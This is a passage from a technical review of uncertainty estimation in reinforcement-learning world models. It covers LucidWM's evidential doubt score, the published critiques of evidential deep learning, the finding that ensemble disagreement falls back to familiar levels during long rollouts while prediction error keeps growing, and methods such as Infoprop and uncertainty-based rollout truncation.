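- In the *repainted room*, every wall stays in place but looks different.
- In the *new room*, the walls look familiar but the layout is one the model has never seen.

A score that measures only appearance should rise in the repainted room and stay low in the new one. LucidWM's doubt score rose above its threshold in both. In the new room, it rose each time the agent faced the opening and fell when the agent turned away. For this comparison, LucidWM replayed the same actions on the training map and used the difference in score, which removes changes caused by the route.

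The result in the new room thus suggests that LucidWM responds to more than texture. The repainted room is a separate success only if doubt should depend on evidence. If doubt should depend on error, the tester needs to know whether the new paint made the model's predictions worse, because the agent could still move through the room exactly as before. The alarm goes off in both rooms, so a user cannot tell from it whether the walls have moved or only changed colour.

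In the repainted room, LucidWM's alarm went off under all 28 combinations of threshold and required duration, so the result does not depend on a favourable choice of threshold. The formula applied to the unmodified model triggered an alarm under 4 of the 28.

Wen and colleagues also repainted the deep half of a dead end and had the agent turn around whenever its uncertainty stayed above the threshold for three frames. The agent reached its goal in 190 steps with this rule, compared with 362 without it, when it circled the dead end. This is only one pair of runs, and they did not test an agent that turned around for an unrelated reason, which might have escaped just as quickly. Better evidence comes from where the rule triggered turns. Across the two altered maps, 143 of 145 were inside a changed room.

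### Replacing actions with random ones

The second test starts rollouts from real states and replaces the actions with random ones drawn evenly from the permitted range. It measures the average score under random actions divided by the average under the true actions. A ratio of 1 means the score does not respond to the change in actions.

Wen and colleagues ran the comparison on four tasks with each of the four models: three simulated control tasks and Crafter, an open-world survival game. The table shows results for four of the sixteen combinations. Walker is a two-legged robot, and cheetah is a running robot.

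| Score | DreamerV3, walker | DreamerV3, cheetah | EMERALD, walker | OC-STORM, walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LucidWM | 1.30 | 2.33 | 3.13 | 5.62 |
| LucidWM's formula on the unmodified model | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.06 | 1.10 | 2.08 | 1.08 |
| Disagreement of five transition heads | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.53 | 4.18 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 4.37 |
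| Separately trained evidence head | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LucidWM responded most strongly in every combination. On DreamerV3, the other scores responded weakly to random actions, with none exceeding 1.14 on any of the four tasks. On OC-STORM's walker, however, disagreement reached 4.18 and dropout 4.37, against LucidWM's 5.62. On EMERALD's walker, dropout fell to a twentieth of its normal value. How well a score works clearly depends on the model, so a tester can't assume that a ranking from one model holds for another.

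The separately trained evidence head did not respond at all. Training the evidence as part of the world model may be essential, or this version may have been poorly tuned. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio depends on a score's units and doesn't account for the score's normal variation. Suppose one score rises from 100 to 103 and usually varies by about 1, while another rises from 10 to 13 and usually varies by about 10. Their ratios are 1.03 and 1.30. If both follow bell curves, the first has an AUROC of 0.98 for detecting random actions and the second only 0.58. Some of the scores with flat results on DreamerV3 could therefore still provide a useful warning.

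For LucidWM itself, a separate experiment avoids this problem. Wen and colleagues ran 48 rollouts of 40 random actions each with DreamerV3's walker and compared the doubt with its 95th percentile on familiar states. The median rollout crossed that line within ten steps, and by the end nine in ten were above it. The unmodified model's doubt never moved. (The next section covers cases where uncertainty falls again as a rollout continues.)

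Random actions are also only one kind of novelty, because they stay within the permitted range. In a game with a fixed list of commands, the model may have seen each command before, but not in that state. The ratio also doesn't separate a response to the action from a response to the unfamiliar states it leads to. Computing the ratio for the first step alone would separate them.

The ratio's main limitation is that it leaves out prediction error. A score could double under random actions even if the model predicted their effects perfectly. The control tasks run in simulators, so a tester could apply the same random actions there and measure the error.

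### Comparing the doubt with error

Wen and colleagues do compare doubt with error in other experiments. For rollouts, they convert the doubt at each step into a *trust* between 0 and 1 and multiply the trusts from successive steps. Two steps with a doubt of 0.4 each leave a trust of about 0.37, and later steps can't raise it.

The researchers ranked imagined steps by trust, discarded the least trusted fifth, and measured how much the average error fell. Later steps usually have larger errors, and on three control tasks, ranking by depth (the number of steps since the start) worked as well as ranking by trust or entropy. The researchers therefore repeated the test among steps at the same depth. Averaged over ten runs on four tasks, discarding steps by trust then reduced the average error by 11.0%, compared with 6.8% for single-step doubt and 3.6% for entropy.

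This result is the study's most direct evidence that LucidWM's uncertainty score identifies bad predictions. The gain is modest, and four of the six measures compared were versions of that score. The comparison did not include an ensemble, the most common alternative, so it does not show that LucidWM tracks error better than an ensemble does.

A second experiment followed one model as it learned to control the cheetah. Its doubt about the next step fell from 0.194 after 48,000 steps of experience to 0.093 after 180,000, while its pixel error fell almost 25-fold. Doubt should fall as experience grows, and it did. If W is 2, these values correspond to about 8 and 20 units of evidence, so the units are not literal counts of experience.

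The alarm also went off before each of twenty consecutive falls by the cheetah, typically four steps ahead, whereas an alarm based on entropy missed all of them. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these figures because they cover only the falls.

In Crafter, weighting the imagined rewards by trust slightly reduced deaths, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps over 50 seeds. At each step the agent imagined eight futures and acted on the one with the best score. It chose among the same futures with and without the weighting, so this is a fairer comparison than the single trip out of the dead end.

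### Objections to learning evidence by minimising a loss

LucidWM uses *evidential deep learning*, a family of methods in which a network predicts both the probabilities and how strongly the data support them. The main objection from published critics is that training recordings contain outcomes but not how uncertain the network should be about them.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, illustrate this with a coin. A learner's estimate that the probability of heads is 0.7 should be much less certain after 7 heads in 10 tosses than after 7,000 in 10,000. They prove that a common type of evidential loss is lowest when the learner reports complete certainty in both cases. Adding a penalty for certainty prevents this, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the size of the penalty, which the designer chooses.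 The table shows how large this effect is in their simulation of a fair coin, on a scale where 0 is complete certainty and about 10 is complete ignorance.

| Strength of the pull | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

With the strongest pull, the learner's uncertainty after 100,000 tosses is the same as after 1,000 tosses with a pull of 0.1. The C3 probe avoids this difficulty because the recordings contain the answer to its yes-or-no question. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that there seems to be no equivalent strictly proper scoring rule for a model's uncertainty about its own probabilities.

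Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential doubt with how much an ordinary network's predictions vary across training sets. They drew 100 training sets from the same source and trained a network on each. The evidential networks' doubt differed substantially from the measured variation, especially in the half of the input range that had no training data. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that the size of the doubt has no quantitative meaning. Evidential methods often detect unfamiliar inputs well anyway, which they think is probably because detection requires only that unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones.

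Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, likewise describe the methods as detecting unfamiliar inputs but quantifying uncertainty poorly. They also repeat an earlier concern that a network that outputs the evidence directly can produce arbitrary values on unseen data. LucidWM's evidence at an unfamiliar state is therefore itself an extrapolation. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends high doubt away from the training data as an intended effect of the pull towards ignorance, but a particular network may still show low doubt there.

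The dispute has continued into 2026. The review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the estimated epistemic uncertainty may not vanish even with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the criticism and uses an evidential method only as a practical stand-in for uncertainty.

### How far the replies go

Wen and colleagues accept that fitting the data cannot determine the amount of evidence, citing both Bengs and colleagues and Jürgens and colleagues. They argue that the pull towards zero in LucidWM determines this amount in a principled way. For a table of separate pairings, they prove that this pull adds only a small excess to the doubt, and that the excess shrinks as recordings accumulate. With a strength of 0.1, the doubt in the example of eight pushes settles at 0.24, close to the 0.20 given by the counts.

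However, the excess is not always added to the level given by the counts. In the same proof, the doubt about a well-recorded pairing approaches K times the probability of its least likely class. Suppose gusts of wind send the pendulum into each of three ranges equally often. The doubt then stays at 3 × 1/3 = 1 even after a million recordings, although the only uncertainty left is aleatoric. The problem is smaller when some classes almost never occur, which is more likely with the 16 or 32 classes these models use. A tester can check for it by adding known noise to a familiar part of the simulator and seeing whether the doubt falls with more data.

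In the ablation that varies the strength of the pull, the walker's total reward stayed between 924 and 949 for strengths between 0.0003 and 0.01, so the choice hardly affected the agent's performance. But the critics' objection is about the reported uncertainty, and the reward results do not show whether the uncertainty changed with the strength of the pull.

The objections matter less when LucidWM serves as an alarm than when it multiplies trust values along a rollout or weights rewards by them, because those calculations depend on the size of the uncertainty.

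LucidWM's developers also designed both main tests, chose the measures and set up the rival scores. No independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026. Hansen and Wang found that failures were linked to thin data coverage, which supports the idea behind LucidWM but does not test its score. A replication could use the same four models, let supporters of the rival methods tune their own scores, and measure the true error after every random action.

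## When confidence returns during a long prediction

A planner may look fifty steps ahead, so scoring only the first step of each trial checks very little of what the planner uses. Errors build up along a rollout, and a rollout that starts outside the training region can drift back into it. The model's uncertainty then returns to its usual level even though the prediction is wrong.

### How errors build up

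Each step of a rollout adds a new error and passes on the errors from earlier steps. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) treats these as separate factors, and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows how they combine. Suppose that a single step adds an error of at most ε, and that the model turns a difference of d between two states into a difference of at most L × d between its predictions. After k steps the error is at most

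ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

For 50 steps this is about 10ε if L is 0.9, 50ε if L is 1, and 1,164ε if L is 1.1. In practice L depends on the state. When *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* varied LeWM's input state but kept the actions the same, the model's sensitivity to small differences changed substantially. The real pendulum's sensitivity also varies, as a small difference in angle can grow by about 37% every tenth of a second near the upright position but hardly grows at all near the bottom.

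A small L also makes long predictions nearly independent of their starting state. If L is 0.9, the gap between two rollouts with different starts and the same actions shrinks by 99.5% within 50 steps. That would be correct for a pendulum with heavy friction, but not for a frictionless one released at 150 degrees.

The formula still holds in that case, because ε has to cover the model's one-step error at the states the real pendulum passes through, where the error can be very large. The uncertainty score, however, comes from the states in the model's own rollout. Once those resemble the training data, the score can be low even though the real pendulum is in a very different state.

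### Three kinds of rollout

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether this happens in the recurrent latent models of the Dreamer family, which predict from a running summary of past images and actions. They compared three kinds of rollout, each 50 steps long:

- In a *closed-loop* rollout, the model receives no images after the start, and the trained policy chooses each action from the latest predicted state. Dreamer agents learn from rollouts of this kind.
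- In an *open-loop* rollout, the model also receives no images, but the actions come from a list fixed in advance. The policy cannot react to the predictions, so the actions can stop suiting the predicted states.
- In an *observation-corrected* rollout, which the paper calls posterior-informed, a new image updates the summary at every step, and the model only ever predicts one step ahead.

The observation-corrected rollouts act as a control. If they stay accurate and the closed-loop rollouts don't, the errors come from predicting many steps without new images.

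### The Biased Dreams experiment

The four simulated tasks were swinging a pole upright on a cart, running as a cheetah, hopping on one leg and running on two legs. For each task, Berger and colleagues trained two versions of the model, one with Gaussian latent variables and one with categorical ones. They trained each version from five random seeds, with a million steps of experience per run. They also trained five separate networks to predict the next latent state and used the disagreement among them as the uncertainty score.

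They collected 1,000 rollouts of each kind from each trained model, starting from random states. They took the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts. The unfamiliar starts came partly from open-loop rollouts, where mismatched actions tend to produce high disagreement. They then ran ten new rollouts from every start, for a total of 500 rollouts per task in each group.

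To measure the true error, they added a small network that reads the robot's body position from the latent state. They set the simulator to the rollout's starting position, replayed its actions, and compared the predicted and simulated positions at each step, leaving out how far the robot had travelled. The extra network made almost no difference to how well the agents learned, so the models tested were close to ordinary ones.

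Error grew steadily in closed-loop rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar starts, but it began high in those from unfamiliar starts and soon fell to the familiar level, even as the error kept growing. This happened with both versions of the model.

In the observation-corrected rollouts, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate. From unfamiliar starts, the error was high at first and fell as images arrived. Some of this early error may come from the network that reads body positions, which may be inaccurate in unusual states. That network is unlikely to explain why error later grew from familiar starts in rollouts without images, because it gave accurate positions when the model received images.

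Closed-loop rollouts also systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, while observation-corrected rollouts predicted reward accurately. Berger and colleagues suggest that the rollouts drift towards states that are well represented in the recorded data, which for a trained agent are also the states where it performs well. An agent that learns from such rollouts could wrongly learn to expect a return to good performance after a mistake.

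### The pictures of drift

To see where the rollouts went, Berger and colleagues compressed the latent states to two dimensions and drew arrows showing the model's typical movement at each point. A rollout from an unfamiliar starting point joined the main flow of arrows. They call this *attractor behaviour*, after physical systems that settle into the same pattern from many starting points.

For contrast, they made the same figure for an ensemble that predicts a simulated cheetah's joint positions and speeds directly, without images. Its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable and its error grew, but disagreement was high, so a user would still have had a warning late in the rollout.

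The contrast is weaker than it looks. The ensemble's unfamiliar example was chosen because it had the highest average disagreement of the rollouts, so it was bound to show high disagreement. The two cheetahs also come from different simulation packages and have different policies. The latent picture shows only the best-performing of the five runs, and plotting in two dimensions can make separate paths appear to merge. Berger and colleagues describe the pictures as observations rather than definitive findings and leave a formal account of the attractor to future work.

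Other studies have found related behaviour. In earlier work on a different task, Seo and colleagues saw an imagined car jump from an unrecorded region to a safe place. Hansen and Wang found that an encoder can replace an unfamiliar maze with a familiar one before any prediction starts.

Uncertainty does not always return to normal, though. In the LucidWM test with random actions, it was still above the alarm threshold at the end of nine in ten rollouts. Hansen and Wang's signals also tracked error well over 24-frame sequences, but they gave only one score per sequence, on familiar tasks, so they would not reveal a drop in uncertainty partway through.

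### What the choice of starts explains

Berger and colleagues used disagreement to choose the unfamiliar starting states and then tracked the same disagreement, which is a form of the circular labelling described in "Declaring which starting states are in-distribution". Some of the fall in disagreement would therefore have happened even without an attractor.

Each trained model supplied roughly 100,000 candidate states, so the ten highest scores were extreme values. If the scores followed a bell curve, those ten would average about four standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between one step's score and the next were 0.5, the expected score would fall to two standard deviations above the mean after one step and 0.5 after three, just because extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones.

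Selection cannot explain why the error grew, because the simulator measured the error independently. It also cannot explain why disagreement stayed low for the familiar starts while their error increased. Those starts had the lowest scores, so selection alone would have made their disagreement rise. The reward result doesn't depend on selection, since it uses the 1,000 random starts.

Much of the growth in error could also come from small mistakes that an unstable body magnifies. The policy chose its actions to suit the predicted body position, and the simulator then replayed them without letting the policy adjust. A two-legged robot that receives even slightly wrong corrections soon falls over. Disagreement about the next step would not reveal this source of error, because each predicted step can be nearly right for the state it starts from.

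The evidence that disagreement fails to track error over long rollouts is therefore stronger than the evidence that an attractor causes this failure. A better test would start from a held-out range of physical states and compute disagreement along both the model's rollout and the simulator's path under the same actions, encoded from its images. If disagreement falls along the rollout but stays high along the simulator's path, the rollout has drifted back to familiar states and the simulator has not. If it falls along both, the simulator has also returned to familiar states, so lower disagreement about the next step is reasonable.

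### A pendulum rollout in which doubt falls

Suppose a latent model of the pendulum, trained on swings of up to 60 degrees, starts with the weight at rest at 150 degrees and the motor off. The angle changes constantly, so the table gives the angle at which the weight would next turn back, which stays at 150 degrees on the real pendulum without friction. The numbers for the model are invented, and a doubt of 1 is usual for familiar swings. The last two columns show a familiar start at 30 degrees.

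| Step | Predicted turning angle | Error | Doubt | Total doubt so far | Error, familiar start | Doubt, familiar start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141° | 9° | 8 | 8 | 0.2° | 1 |
| 2 | 122° | 28° | 6 | 14 | 0.4° | 1 |
| 3 | 96° | 54° | 3 | 17 | 0.6° | 1 |
| 4 | 74° | 76° | 1.5 | 18.5 | 0.8° | 1 |
| 5 | 63° | 87° | 1 | 19.5 | 1° | 1 |
| 10 | 60° | 90° | 1 | 24.5 | 2° | 1 |
| 50 | 60° | 90° | 1 | 64.5 | 10° | 1 |

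By step 5 the model is predicting an ordinary swing, and its uncertainty is at a normal level. Ranking the first five steps by uncertainty gives the exact reverse of ranking them by error, so the rank correlation is −1.

A test of only the first step would pass this model, because its uncertainty at that step is eight times the usual level. A test that averages uncertainty over each 50-step rollout would also pass it, because the rollout from the new start has both the larger error and the higher average uncertainty, at 1.29 compared with 1 for the familiar start.

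The tester can see the fault by plotting doubt and error against step number, with a pair of lines for each test cell. In this example, the error lines move apart while the doubt lines meet. The tester can also compute the AUROC at each step for telling new starts from familiar ones from the model's doubt. Here it would start at 1 and fall to 0.5 by step 5.

For latent models with no readable physical state, *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) plots the distance between the predicted latent state and the state encoded from the real observation at the same time. It divides this by the average distance between unrelated states, so a value of 1 means the prediction is no closer to the encoded observation than an unrelated state is on average. An encoder that maps unfamiliar scenes onto familiar ones would make this distance too small, so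 a tester with a simulator should also measure the physical error.

### Carrying doubt forward

In the table, the estimated uncertainty about the next step is low at step 10, but the state that step starts from is already wrong. One remedy is to keep a running record of uncertainty and include it in the estimate for each later prediction.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called Infoprop. It uses an ensemble whose members each predict a bell curve, and it estimates how much information about the real next state is lost because the members disagree. With a single state variable, let a be the variance due to noise in the world and b the variance due to disagreement. After the model has drawn its prediction, the variance that remains in the estimate of the real state is

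a × b ÷ (a + b)

This is zero when the members agree and cannot exceed *a*, so the members also have to predict a realistic amount of noise. Infoprop converts the result to an entropy and adds it up along the rollout. A rollout stops if any step loses more information than 99% of the steps in the recorded data, or if the total exceeds a hundred times the loss of a very precise step (the first percentile).

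On a simulated hopping robot, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps whose values stayed close to those in the real data. Two earlier methods, which stopped after about ten steps, produced severe outliers. The comparison covers one of the robot's state variables and shows that the overall spread of values was realistic, but a rollout can have realistic values and still wrongly predict what follows from its starting state. Infoprop did not produce longer rollouts on a four-legged robot, and learning was unstable on a humanoid.

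The running total of doubt preserves the early warning, but the warning weakens as the prediction continues. In the pendulum table, the new start has 4.6 times the total doubt of the familiar one at step 4 but only 1.3 times as much at step 50, so a tester should compare totals at the same step. The total also misses errors that the members share. Infoprop relies on such errors being negligible where it uses the model, but the latent models in *Biased Dreams* accumulated error with little disagreement when predicting from familiar starts.

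All of Infoprop's tests used physical states rather than images. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) say that latent models behave fundamentally differently, and they leave it to future work to adapt the method.

LucidWM multiplies its trust values along the rollout, and UNISafe keeps the worst safety margin, so later confidence cannot cancel an early alarm. Wen and colleagues also considered carrying the uncertainty forward in the predicted state. They found that after one step the uncertainty settles at a level that depends only on the current step, so information about earlier uncertainty is lost.

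### Cutting rollouts short

A system can also stop a rollout as soon as doubt crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the pendulum rollout would end at step 1, and the later fall in doubt would not matter. This works only if the system checks doubt at every step and doubt is high at some point. In *Biased Dreams*, doubt stayed low while the error grew in rollouts that began from familiar states, so a threshold would probably not have stopped them.

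*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, published in September 2026, uses the idea while training a model of a four-legged robot. During training, the model predicts up to 32 steps but stops early if the average disagreement in a batch reaches a threshold. The threshold is the disagreement at the second step after a warm-up period. As the model improves, its rollouts get longer. The table compares this method with fixed rollout lengths and with RWM-U, which the method builds on. Errors are measured on standardised states and averaged over three seeds.

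| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Total rollout steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| RWM-U | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Cut short by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

By cutting rollouts short, the method used 72% fewer rollout steps than training with a fixed length of 32, and it had the lowest error over 160 steps. Training with a fixed length of 8 gave the lowest error over 32 steps, so the benefit is in long forecasts. The test recordings came from the same data collection as the training recordings, so the results don't show that the method detects rollouts from unfamiliar starting points.

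The method also never stops a rollout before its fourth step, so that every batch contributes at least four steps to training. That makes sense during training, but a planner using the same rule could miss the warning. In the pendulum example, doubt has already fallen to 1.5 by step 4, so with a threshold of 2 the rollout would run to the end.

Other systems use similar rules when agents learn or act. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) stops a robot arm's predictions when the variance among samples passes the 90th percentile of its training values, and never predicts more than ten steps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) has no fixed limit on length and uses only uncertainty to stop rollouts, so they can run long wherever the model appears reliable. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty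 to exclude unreliable imagined rollouts from an agent's training, and reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. A fixed limit is still a useful backup, because without one a rollout that has drifted back to familiar states can continue indefinitely.

A tester can base that limit on measured error. In *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, Wang (2026) uses the one-step error (corresponding to ε in the formula above) and an estimate of how fast differences grow (corresponding to L) to calculate how many steps to trust. Conformal calibration then adjusts the result. The method is for latent models of systems with known symmetries. As with other conformal thresholds, the guarantee does not cover unfamiliar starts.

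### Training uncertainty to grow with the horizon

A model can also learn to be less certain about the distant future. In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) use videos without action labels to train an ensemble to predict frames at randomly chosen distances into the future. An extra term in the loss encourages the predicted variance to grow with that distance. After further training on control tasks, the model outperformed earlier methods on three sets of benchmarks.

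This addresses the low uncertainty that Berger and colleagues found late in rollouts, but good control performance doesn't show that the variance matches the error. If the variance depended only on the number of steps, it would grow just as much from a familiar start as from an unfamiliar one. On the pendulum, starts at 30 and 150 degrees would have the same variance at step 50, although their errors are 10 and 90 degrees respectively.

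Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these latent models learn their dynamics, in which case better uncertainty estimates alone would not solve it. To check a proposed remedy, a tester can compare the model's uncertainty at the same step for predictions that begin from familiar and unfamiliar states, then check whether higher uncertainty goes with larger errors within each group. An uncertainty score that depends only on the number of steps predicted would fail both checks.
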